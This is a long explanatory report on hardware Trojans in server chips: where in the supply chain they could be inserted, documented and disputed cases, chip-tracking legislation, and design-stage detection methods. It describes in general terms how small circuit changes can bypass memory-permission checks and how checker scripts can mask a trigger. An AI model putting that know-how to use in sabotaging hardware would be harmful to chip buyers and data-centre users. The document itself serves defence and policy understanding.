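# Hardware backdoors from chip design to the data centre: how they could enter and how each stage can be overseen

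## How is a server chip made and housed, and what is a backdoor in it?

A hardware backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a computer that someone has built into its physical parts rather than its programs. Much of the research concerns one type, the hardware Trojan, which is a deliberate, concealed change to a chip's circuit that makes it do something its buyer did not ask for. The concern arises because most companies that design advanced chips no longer manufacture them, so a server's processor passes through many firms before it is used, many of which could alter the chip or the files that describe it. Levine (2020) reports in *The Die is Cast*, an overview of hardware security, that a single semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers. No company sees the whole chain, according to SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, in its summary of a talk by Daniel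 O'Loughlin of the chip designer Qualcomm.

AMD, a US company that designs server processors, describes a typical arrangement in its 2025 annual report. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the silicon wafers for AMD's high-performance chips, and GlobalFoundries makes some wafers on older processes. Partners in the Asia-Pacific region package and test the chips. Equipment makers and contract manufacturers then build them into servers, many for the large cloud companies.

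### From specification to layout file

A processor begins as a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and with how much power. The chip company holds it, and customers and planning staff often contribute to it. Someone who can edit the specification can add a weakness that honest engineers then build. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by Germany's Cyberagentur, assumes that the specification is sound. But MITRE, a US non-profit, includes tampering with a chip's requirements in its catalogue of attack patterns. Rambus, a company that sells security circuits for chips, reports that the US National Security Agency's guidance of August 2026 also puts this stage first in its list of exposed stages.

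Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code. Like a computer program, this code is text. It describes how data moves between the chip's small storage cells (registers) and what logic acts on it along the way. An engineer with permission to edit the RTL can add a few lines to it. A tampered text editor, which Sisejkovic and colleagues list as a threat, could do the same.

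Designers of modern processors license some ready-made circuit blocks, called third-party IP, and connect them to their own. Memory controllers and clock circuits are common purchases, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on chip supply chains from a blockchain research organisation. The vendor of a block can hide extra logic in it, and Levine points out that the buyer gets no golden reference, meaning a copy known to be clean, to check it against. Hidden logic in a popular block could also spread widely, since the leading vendors' designs can end up in tens of billions of chips a year.

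Electronic design automation (EDA) tools turn the RTL into a layout that a factory can use. One tool converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, choosing the gates from a library of pre-drawn ones called standard cells. Another places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII. An EDA tool handles the whole design, so someone who corrupts the tool can reach any part of the chip, though the corrupted tool would have to find a suitable spot and make the change without human help. The tools' plug-ins are easier to attack. Many have no digital signature to prove where they came from, according to *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), a white paper published by Intel.

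Some chip companies hand the conversion to an outside design house, whose staff then have the full RTL or netlist and work where the chip company can't see them. Design houses also commonly add test circuitry, which consists of extra wires and registers that let engineers read the chip's internal state. The manufacturer should disable this access before sale. Levine counts adding the circuitry as another opportunity for a malicious change.

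### From masks to a packaged chip

The layout file goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) names three parties who could insert or alter cells at this point: a compromised foundry, one rogue process engineer inside an honest foundry, and someone who intercepts the file on its way there.

The foundry, or a specialist mask shop, converts the drawing into masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The foundry then builds up the chip by depositing material, etching it away and implanting charged atoms that tune the electrical behaviour of each transistor. Metal wiring comes last, in 20 or more layers on a complex chip. Foundry staff could edit or swap a mask, or change the chemistry of a step without altering the drawing. But the drawing shows them only shapes,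 so to target a particular function they must first work out which shapes perform it.

After a first round of tests, the wafer is sawn into pieces called dies, and each die gets a package that protects it and connects it to the outside. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that can have access to the chip during packaging, testing and related steps. A packaging firm could enclose an extra component, such as an antenna, or substitute another die. A dishonest tester could pass a chip that should fail. Somebody also has to load the chip's secret keys and set the fuses that permanently switch features on or off. Areno warns that an insider at this step could install weak keys or leave a feature enabled that should be disabled.

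Sources differ on whether anyone can still add a Trojan to the circuit itself at this stage. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, say this can happen only before packaging, while Levine lists editing circuits on finished silicon among the possible attacks. The two views can be reconciled if the cut-off is a rule of thumb and late changes are possible but limited.

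### From circuit board to data centre

The server maker mounts the processor on a board beside memory, network chips and power circuits, most of which come from other companies. The maker's staff could solder on an extra chip, swap a genuine part for a doctored one, or load altered firmware, the low-level software stored in a device's own memory. A doctored part may be detectable when powered on, because of an unusual current draw or data rate, but an inspector who only looks at the board will miss it. Carriers and warehouse staff could tamper with a machine in the same ways while it is in transit, after the most thorough tests are over.

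The last stop is the data centre. The company that owns the server may also own the building, or it may rent space there. Its technicians, visiting repair contractors and, in rented space, the landlord's staff can get near the machine, while the customer whose programs run on it usually never sees it. Those with access cannot change the processor's design, but they can open the case, attach a device, replace a part or rewrite firmware.

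Someone tampering with a server may not need to open its case. A server board normally has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. Whoever controls the BMC can do much of what a person standing at the machine could do, so locking the doors only partly controls access to the server.

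Customers who don't want to depend on the operator's honesty can use two related technologies. Confidential computing uses processor features, such as Intel's SGX and TDX, to keep data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Remote attestation gives the customer evidence that they are connected to such a machine. When the server starts, the processor checks the firmware and produces a report signed with a secret key inside the chip. An attestation service checks the signature against its register of genuine chips and issues a certificate, which the customer examines before sending any data.

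Both depend on the supply chain just described. Flashbots warns that someone who handled the chip during manufacture may have kept a copy of its key, and that the attestation service might issue a false certificate. Even if neither happens, a valid signature shows which chip produced it and what firmware that chip loaded, but is no evidence that the circuit matches the design.

### What counts as a hardware Trojan

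Researchers describe a Trojan in two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, and the payload is what it then does.

Suppose a processor has a circuit that decides whether a program may read a given piece of memory. The circuit outputs 1 for "allowed" and 0 for "refused". A dishonest engineer adds a comparator that outputs 1 only when a particular 64-bit number passes through the processor, and joins the two outputs so that a 1 from either counts as permission. The comparator is the trigger, and the connection that overrides a refusal is the payload. Together they form a backdoor, because an accomplice who has the number can write an innocent-looking program that uses it and then read the memory of everyone else on the machine. If the engineer had instead wired the comparator to halt the chip, the addition would still be a Trojan, but it would be a kill switch and would not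 give anyone access.

The example also shows why ordinary testing is bad at finding triggered Trojans. A 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need some 585 years to try them all. Factory tests look for failures in the functions engineers asked for, and no honest engineer knows about this one. Some Trojans have no trigger and act all the time. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which presents a tool for finding Trojans in RTL, sorts payloads into those that change what the chip does, leak information, deny service or degrade performance.

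Three other problems look similar from the buyer's side.

An accidental design flaw can do as much damage as a deliberate one. Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that researchers made public in 2018, let programs obtain data they had no right to, on processors that nobody had tampered with. Sisejkovic and colleagues make intent part of their definition, and treat an unintended change as equivalent to a random fault. This distinction is hard to apply in a laboratory, because an inspector who finds a suspicious circuit can't tell from it why it was put there. A careful saboteur therefore has a reason to make a Trojan look like a mistake.

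A firmware implant is malicious software in a device's low-level code. It can remain after the operating system is reinstalled, and Areno notes that many devices run their firmware without first checking that it is authentic. But because the implant is software, the owner can in principle read out the firmware, compare it with the manufacturer's copy and overwrite it.

A counterfeit part is an illegitimate chip sold as a legitimate one. The usual motive is money, and the usual harm is that the part fails early. Someone could also make a counterfeit that works exactly like the original but contains a Trojan.

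### Why a change in silicon matters more than one in software

A software company that learns of a backdoor in its program can send every customer a corrected version within days. According to Levine, chips have no comparable fix, and the remedy for a malicious insertion is to replace the device. Updates can sometimes make programs avoid a bad circuit, and they did reduce the risk from Spectre and Meltdown. But this works only when someone knows about the problem and the chip can function without the affected feature. Otherwise, an operator with tens of thousands of identical processors might have to replace them all.

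The other reason is that all software depends on the chip it runs on. An operating system sets the rules about which program may read which parts of memory, but the processor enforces them. Encryption software computes with the processor's arithmetic circuits and keeps its keys in the processor's registers. A security scanner is also a program, so every result it reports comes from the chip. In the invented example above, the memory rules would be correct and the code that sets them would pass any audit, but the accomplice would still read the data.

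Permanence is also a disadvantage for the attacker. A Trojan in a layout file goes into every chip made from that file, years before the attacker can be sure where any of them will end up, and it stays there as evidence that nobody can remove.

### Where a chip can be compromised, and by whom

The chain can be compromised at three points: design, fabrication and hosting access. Design runs from the specification to the layout file, and fabrication runs from the masks to the packaged and tested chip. Hosting access covers what people can do to a finished machine in a data centre. Board assembly and delivery are closer to hosting access than to fabrication, because the attacker there also works by adding to a finished chip, swapping it or reprogramming what surrounds it.

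Sisejkovic and colleagues try to score each link in this chain by the effort an attack would take and the impact it would have. The effort score is κ/τ, where κ runs from 1 for readable RTL to 5 for a finished device, and τ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one. The impact score is τ × δ, where δ is 2 for someone with direct access to the design and 1 for someone without it. A link is more attractive to an attacker if its effort score is low and its impact score is high.

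| Who makes the change | What they hold | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the chip company | RTL | 1 | 2 |
| Employee of an outside design house | RTL | 0.5 | 4 |
| Employee of an outside design house | Netlist | 1 | 4 |
| Foundry employee | Layout file | 1.5 | 4 |
| Employee of a packaging or assembly firm | Chip | 2 | 2 |
| Employee of an equipment maker | Finished device | 2.5 | 2 |

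The study concludes that design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat. That order is reasonable, but the scores are judgements, and the scoring scheme's assumptions determine part of the result. The scheme gives the chip company's own engineer half the impact score of an engineer at a design house, only because it labels one workplace trusted and the other not. An insider who got the same lines of RTL past review would do the same harm at either workplace. The study does not score data-centre operators.

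The number of people involved also matters. A lone insider has to get the change past colleagues who review code, compare files and run tests, so an honest employer's internal controls are a defence. A dishonest company runs those controls itself, so the only useful checks are those that outsiders carry out on what it delivers. Companies that collude can defeat some of those checks too, for instance when the firm that tests the chips is working with the firm that altered them.

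Most academic work assumes a single attacker. Sisejkovic and colleagues doubt that this is the most likely case. In their alternative, an employee of the chip company reveals which aircraft a processor is for, a design house adds the Trojan, an assembly firm supplies the antenna that triggers it, and someone at the aircraft manufacturer fits that chip to the intended plane. Each has an easier job than a lone attacker would, and Rekhi and colleagues, writing for the US standards agency NIST, also rate the threat as more severe when people at several stages work together. But the plot involves people at four organisations, any of whom could confess, and Sisejkovic and colleagues acknowledge that it would take a great deal of planning and money.

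## Has hardware been subverted in practice?

Governments have spent large sums on rigging equipment that their targets then bought or used. But nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a foundry added a Trojan to a customer's chip. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024), written for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, looked for real cases and found only two public reports, both disputed. The confirmed cases of tampering all involve whole devices. The table lists the cases roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

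| Case | What changed, or allegedly changed | Stage | Who says so | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Encryption method in cipher machines | Design | Leaked CIA and West German histories; a Swiss parliamentary inquiry | Nobody, in substance |
| NSA interception | Implants added to network equipment | Delivery | Leaked NSA documents | Nobody; the NSA would not discuss specific methods |
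| Pagers in Lebanon | Explosive hidden in battery packs | Device assembly | Israel's prime minister; Reuters | The brand's owner denies making them |
| Actel chip | Undocumented access to the chip's settings | Design, probably | Two researchers | The manufacturer, which calls it a test facility |
| Supermicro boards | Extra chip on server boards | Board assembly | Bloomberg's anonymous sources | Supermicro, Apple and Amazon |
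| Nvidia H20 | Tracking or remote shutdown | Design | China's internet regulator, as a suspicion | Nvidia |

### Documented tampering with devices

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines, which scramble messages, to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, from internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and its West German counterpart had secretly bought the company in 1970. The CIA remained an owner until 2018. Some customers got secure machines, but the rest got machines with encryption that looked sound and that American codebreakers could break, at times in seconds. US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the foreign ownership later that year.

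Most of Crypto AG's staff knew nothing about this. In 1977 the NSA suddenly could no longer read Syria's messages, because a Crypto AG engineer had visited Damascus and repaired the machines without permission. The chief executive, who knew who owned the company, fired the engineer.

The evidence for tampering in transit comes from leaked NSA documents, which describe implants added to equipment that the manufacturer had supplied without them. A 2010 document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff diverting shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installing implants that would later contact the agency, then repacking the goods and sending them on to their buyers. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company denied helping any government to weaken its products. An NSA catalogue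 that Der Spiegel published in 2013 also lists add-on hardware, including a device for two models of Dell server that connected to the processor's debugging port.

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed at least 37 people and injured about 3,000. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the pager operation. Gold Apollo, the Taiwanese company whose brand the pagers carried, said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence; Hungary's government said the firm was only an intermediary. Reuters reported that the explosive was inside the battery packs and that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport-style scanners and found nothing, even though pagers are far simpler than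 servers.

None of the three operations required anyone to alter a chip at a foundry. The attackers owned the company that designed the product, had the parcel in their possession, or controlled the supply of the finished device. They therefore didn't have to work out which shapes in a layout file perform which function, as a foundry employee would.

### Two disputed claims

The better-supported claim about a chip concerns the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose logic the buyer configures after purchase. Actel, which Microsemi later bought, designed it. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported finding a backdoor in the chip. They recovered a secret key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. According to Sahu's summary, the key let them read the buyer's configuration, replace other keys, change low-level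 features of the silicon or permanently damage the device. The chip had military and industrial users, and early press coverage suggested that China was responsible.

Microsemi replied that the researchers had reached an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. It said that it disabled this facility on the chips it shipped, and that no designed feature let anyone bypass a customer's security. Robert Graham, a security consultant, also thought the most likely explanation was a leftover debugging feature, and he saw no evidence of Chinese involvement. The two sides disagree mainly about the circuit's purpose. Test access of some kind existed, but nobody has shown that a saboteur put it there. Whatever the reason for it, undocumented access could still be a serious problem for a buyer whose configuration was secret.

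Bloomberg's claim about Supermicro, a US maker of server boards, was much larger. In October 2018 the magazine reported that operatives from a unit of China's People's Liberation Army had arranged for tiny chips to be added to boards during manufacture in China. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chips supposedly worked with the board's management controller (BMC) to give attackers a way into any network the server joined. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources.

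Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro examined boards and found no malicious hardware. Christopher Wray, the FBI director, told senators to "be careful what you read". The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019), a US study of the risk to weapons, noted that nobody had corroborated the story but said the Air Force should still treat it as a wake-up call. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second long article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

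Levine considers the attack realistic even if the events cannot be verified. That is a fair judgment, since the NSA catalogue describes comparable devices, but it is little evidence that this attack happened. Investigators could photograph, remove and test an extra component on a circuit board, and it is far easier to find than a few altered transistors. Bloomberg reported that the component reached dozens of companies, yet no one has produced a specimen in the eight years since. Bloomberg's account is probably wrong as published, though it could be partly true if the operation was smaller or involved altered firmware.

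### Nvidia's H20 and the American plan to locate chips

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, developed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2023. The US stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Deutsche Welle's Chinese-language report *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain the chip's security risks and hand over supporting material, according to *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) by Xinhua, the state news agency.

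Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives the regulator's two grounds in English. The first was that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and the second was that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Even if accurate, both points concern what Nvidia could build or might have to build, and are not evidence that an H20 contains either feature. The regulator identified no suspicious circuit or behaviour. The accusation also suited the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that within two weeks officials had advised a range of companies against using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work.

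Nvidia denied that its chips contain a backdoor through which anyone could access or control them remotely. Its blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, extended the denial to all its graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip used for most AI work. These denials prove little on their own, since a company with a secret backdoor would deny it too. Nvidia does have a strong commercial motive to keep backdoors out, because it could lose foreign customers everywhere if one were confirmed. But a government could in principle compel the company to add one, or recruit an employee to do it.

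The American proposal behind the dispute is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking restricted chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this smuggling large-scale and assesses location checks as a way to enforce export rules. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by the blogger Rehman (2026), quotes the broad definition of that term, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who can predict an audit has time to move incriminating chips.

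The strictest option relies on pings. In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Congestion or a detour can make a chip look farther away than it is, but no network trick can make it look closer. The check depends on the key staying inside the chip, because a smuggler who extracted the key could answer from a computer near the server.

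In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's request to confirm the account. Nvidia already sells a similar tool. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to monitor their chips across data centres and which could indicate the country each chip is in.

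By late 2026 the dispute was no longer about the H20, and the Chinese regulator does not appear to have published any finding about that chip. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that in August China began letting in limited numbers of the more powerful H200, case by case. James adds that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries and must keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, and that Chinese chips now dominate the market. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that Beijing had attacked the American legislation as a threat to global supply chains.

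The legislation is close to passing. On 8 December a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that would require businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chip Security Act is one of three export-control measures in the bill and that both parties support them. The House had not yet voted on the bill when its text was released.

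### Whether a control that the law requires is a backdoor

Nvidia argues that a mandatory remote kill switch would be a backdoor no matter who controlled it, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The owner could never remove the switch, and anyone who stole the means of operating it could disable many machines at once. Nvidia rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function because that is optional software the owner controls.

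The Clipper chip was an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 while arranging to hold copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade the government's access but didn't let strangers read their messages. Clipper is therefore clearer evidence that a mandated control can fail at its job than that one can help criminals.

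The opposing view is that this control is not a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden by definition, while Congress would debate this control in public and buyers would know about it. A ping also reveals only roughly where a chip is and doesn't let anyone read the owner's data or stop the owner's programs. A company could satisfy the committee's version with site audits, which would not change the chip, if the Commerce Department chose that option.

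Definitions of a backdoor don't settle whether hardware has been subverted in practice. Sahu counts features that governments compel manufacturers to build in as possible backdoors, along with some features that are common knowledge. One of these is the kill switch in John Deere tractors, which became famous in 2022 when Russian troops took a dealer's machines from Ukraine and found them disabled. Another is Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller inside nearly all Intel chipsets since 2008. It runs even when the computer is off, and for a long time the owner could neither disable nor audit it. Intel denies that it is a backdoor.

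The more useful questions are what outsiders could do through the control, and whether the owner can check that they can do nothing else. A location ping whose design is open to inspection would be intrusive but hardly a backdoor. A chip that stopped working unless a foreign authority kept renewing its permission would give that authority real power over the machine, even if Congress had imposed the requirement openly. The passages Rehman quotes are about finding diverted chips and do not mention disabling them. Critics still worry about where the 2025 bill could lead, and Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, a reposted press report, describes it as leaving room for remote kill switches later. For a Chinese buyer, a published requirement for one feature also does not guarantee that the chip contains only that feature.

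### What the lack of confirmed foundry Trojans implies

No foundry Trojan is publicly known, but how strongly this suggests that the risk is small depends on how likely such a Trojan would be to become public. Suppose N of them exist, and each independently has a probability p of exposure. The chance that the public has heard of none is then (1 − p)^N. If p is 20%, ten Trojans would all stay unknown only about 11% of the time, so the clean record would be quite reassuring. If p is 1%, even fifty would all stay unknown about 60% of the time. Nobody knows p, but there are several reasons to think it is low for a Trojan that spies.

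Few people check hardware for tampering, and those who do may well miss it. Levine wrote in 2020 that no method could establish for certain whether someone had tampered with a chip. The National Academies add that purchasers who buy through third parties rarely have the equipment or training for a thorough inspection. Buyers have struggled to catch even crude fakes. Levine recounts that in 2011 US government auditors set up a fictitious company and asked for quotes on military-grade parts whose numbers they had made up. They got at least 40 offers from vendors in China and bought several of the nonexistent parts. In 2018 prosecutors charged a California dealer with repainting and re-marking old chips and selling them as new products from companies such as Intel and Xilinx. These cases are evidence of weak checks rather than of Trojans, but buyers who miss crude fakes are unlikely to catch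 a good forgery.

No buyer's inspection revealed any of these three documented operations. Leaks exposed the NSA's interceptions. Crypto AG's full story emerged half a century after the purchase, although journalists had suspected the company for decades. The pager operation became public when the devices exploded. A Trojan that causes visible destruction would also reveal itself, but one that quietly copies encryption keys might never do so.

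A victim who does find a Trojan may not announce it. Sahu argues that disclosure can hurt a chip company more than a software company, because the chip company may have no patch to offer. An army that found a Trojan in its equipment would not want to reveal which systems were vulnerable, and might prefer to feed the attacker false information. Some Trojans may already be publicly known but look like design mistakes. Sahu calls these "bugdoors".

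The best argument that the risk really is small is that breaking in through software is usually easier. A foundry Trojan takes rare expertise, has to survive the company's own checks and may not reach the intended target, and its discovery could ruin a foundry whose business depends on its customers' trust. An attacker using software can work from another country, try again after a failure and delete much of the evidence. Ordinary malware can badly harm even a chip factory, as it did when poor security practice let it disrupt TSMC's production lines. Attackers with this option seldom need to alter silicon, which is a reason to expect few Trojans even if detection were perfect.

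The cost argument is weaker for the most valuable targets. The Crypto AG and pager operations were expensive and took years, but the governments behind them evidently thought the results worth it. Strong software defences can also push an attacker towards hardware. Hezbollah had adopted pagers because it believed Israel could track its members' mobile phones, which created the demand for the devices that Israel rigged. A data centre that keeps its programs encrypted and checks its firmware can likewise push attackers towards hardware by closing off cheaper attacks. For ordinary buyers, the cost argument and the clean record together justify giving foundry Trojans lower priority than software flaws or tampering in transit. But the clean record is only weak evidence of safety for a military system or a data centre that a hostile state badly wants to enter.

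## How can a backdoor enter while a chip is being designed?

Unlike foundry employees, people who work on a chip's design can read its code, where signals are often named for their function, and edit it in a text editor. This makes the design stage the easiest place to add a backdoor that does something specific. Honest colleagues also have the best chance of finding a backdoor at this stage, because they can read the same code.

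### The malicious processor of 2008

King, Tucek and colleagues showed in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008) that an attacker needs to add little to a processor's design. They made two altered versions of the code for the Leon3, an open-source processor of about 1.79 million logic gates.

The first version had 959 extra gates, an increase of 0.05%, and 68 extra lines of code. When a particular sequence of bytes passed through the processor, the processor stopped checking programs' permission to access memory. Any program that produced the sequence could then read and change the operating system's own memory. The team wrote a program that used this to give itself full administrator rights.

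The second version had 1,341 extra gates and 117 extra lines, which created a hidden mode in which the processor ran instructions that the operating system could not see. An outsider could load the instructions by sending the machine a network packet, which the operating system would inspect and discard. The team used the hidden mode to make the login program accept a password of their choice for any account, and to steal other users' passwords.

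The researchers ran the altered processors on an FPGA board under Linux, and tested the password theft in a simulator. The hidden mode takes over part of the processor's cache (its fast internal memory), which slows other programs and could reveal the backdoor. The slowdown was 13% when the mode was left on permanently. It was only 1.34% when someone quickly logged in through the backdoor and stole a file, compared with 1.32% when someone did the same with the real password. Nobody outside the team tried to find the added lines, so the experiment is evidence of what a small change can do, but not much evidence of whether it would get past a company's reviewers.

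The change can be small because the processor checks memory permissions in one place, and the Trojan only has to alter the result of that check. The hidden mode also saved gates by reusing the processor's cache and debugging circuits. The rest of the attack is software, which can be as complex as the attacker likes and can change after the chip is sold. King and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experimental Trojan of 406 gates that could leak only one kind of encryption key, because its designers had built the whole attack into the circuit.

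The attacker still has to deliver the trigger, which for the 959-gate version requires already having a program on the machine. That requirement would stop many attackers, but it is a weak barrier in a cloud data centre, where anyone can rent time on a processor.

### Four ways in, and what later checks would notice

**An insider edits the RTL.** The company's version-control system records the edit, so a colleague who reads each change could notice it. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, because a Trojan can be very unlikely to activate. *TrojanWhisper* (2024), a study of language models as Trojan detectors, cites RTL Trojans with activation probabilities as low as 6.4 × 10⁻²³, less than the chance of guessing a 64-bit number. Comparing the netlist with the RTL would not reveal the Trojan either, because it would be in both.

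**A vendor hides logic in a licensed block.** The buyer's checks depend on the form in which the block arrives. *TrojanWhisper* distinguishes between soft IP (RTL code), firm IP (a netlist or partly placed design) and hard IP (a finished layout). A buyer can read soft IP but can't single out changes without an earlier clean version. Firm IP is harder to read because it consists of gates with few meaningful names, and the buyer can do little with hard IP except test it. If the block performs a standard function such as encryption, the buyer can compare its outputs with those of an independent implementation. That will expose wrong outputs but not a dormant trigger. Some defence programmes add an official review of third-party IP.

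**A compromised EDA tool adds logic.** The RTL is clean, so reading or testing it will reveal nothing. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture described the best-known software precedent, a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles. Comparing the tool's netlist with the RTL should expose the addition, as long as the comparison program has not been compromised too. Using a checker from a different vendor makes it less likely that one attacker controls both.

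**Someone alters design files or scripts.** Scripts set which files the design tools read, which cell library they use and which warnings they ignore. An attacker could swap a file after reviewers have approved it, or slip a change into the netlist while engineers are making late fixes to it by hand. Checking files against the digital fingerprints of the approved versions would reveal a swap, as would having a second team rebuild the netlist from the approved source.

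Scripts that configure the checks can make a checker skip a block or assume that a signal never changes. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) added Trojan-like logic to netlists to create test material. A standard equivalence checker found that the altered netlists matched the originals because the researchers had set it to hold the trigger at its inactive value. They wanted to make sure the circuits were harmless, but a dishonest engineer could hide the same instruction in a long script.

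### How engineers look for hidden logic

Every design-stage check compares the design with a reference, such as a written rule, an earlier version or a reviewer's idea of what the code should do. If the reference already contains the fault, the check will miss it. All the methods below therefore assume that the specification has not been tampered with, and all except unaided reading assume the same of the tools.

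Code review is the simplest check. A second engineer reads each change, asks what it is for and approves or rejects it. This works only if the reviewer is honest and competent, and the tools later use the approved text. The main difficulty is the amount of code. *SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected hundreds of open-source hardware blocks to test AI reviewers. Its test cases average 3,760 lines across 17 files, and the largest has 46,790 lines. A server processor contains many such blocks. To find the 959-gate backdoor, a reviewer would have had to notice 68 lines in a design of about 11,000.

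Engineers can narrow the search by looking for logic that tests never exercise. While the tests run, the simulator records which lines of code execute and which wires change value. A Trojan that waits for a rare trigger should be in the unexercised logic. Engineers then write a test that reaches each unexercised piece, or ask its author to justify it.

A method called SCOAP estimates how hard each wire is to reach without running any tests. It gives every wire one score for the effort of setting it to 0 (CC0), another for setting it to 1 (CC1), and a third for making its value visible at an output (CO). Setting an input pin to either value costs 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so that costs the sum of the inputs' CC1 scores, plus 1. It outputs 0 if any input is 0, so that costs only the cheapest CC0, plus 1. A trigger that looks for 64 ones on 64 input pins, treated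 as a single gate, therefore costs 65 to switch on and 2 to switch off. Popryho and colleagues combine the scores into a measure of rarity:

R = max(CC0, CC1) + α × CO, with α between 0.5 and 1.

An engineer would inspect the wires with the highest R first. The method assumes that malicious logic is harder to reach than legitimate logic, which is often untrue because legitimate logic such as error handling also runs rarely. Each extra bit in a trigger halves the chance of setting it off at random but adds only about 1 to R, so a practically unreachable trigger may not stand out. An attacker can also build a trigger from a sequence of common values, so that no single clock cycle looks unusual.

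Information-flow tracking looks for what a Trojan does instead of how rarely it acts. The engineer labels some signals as secret, such as the bits of an encryption key, and the tool works out, gate by gate, which other signals could depend on them. The label spreads through each gate unless the gate blocks the secret signal, as an AND gate does when its other input is fixed at 0. The engineer then checks whether the label reaches an output where it doesn't belong. Encrypted output legitimately depends on the key, so somebody has to write exceptions, and a Trojan that leaks through one of them will go undetected. The standard form of the method also cannot detect leaks through power consumption, and a secrecy label will not reveal a kill switch.

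Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee. The engineer writes a property that must always hold, such as "a program without privileges never reads privileged memory". The tool turns the design into logical formulas and searches for a counterexample. In the common form called bounded model checking, it asks whether this can be true for any step up to a limit k:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

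Here I means that s₀ is a legitimate starting state, T means that each state follows from the one before, and ¬P means that the property fails in the last state. A solver treats the secret trigger as an unknown and works out a value for it, rather than trying inputs one at a time. If the surrounding circuit is small, it may therefore find in minutes a 64-bit trigger that a tester would not find for centuries. In principle, checking the property above would have exposed the backdoor in the 2008 processor.

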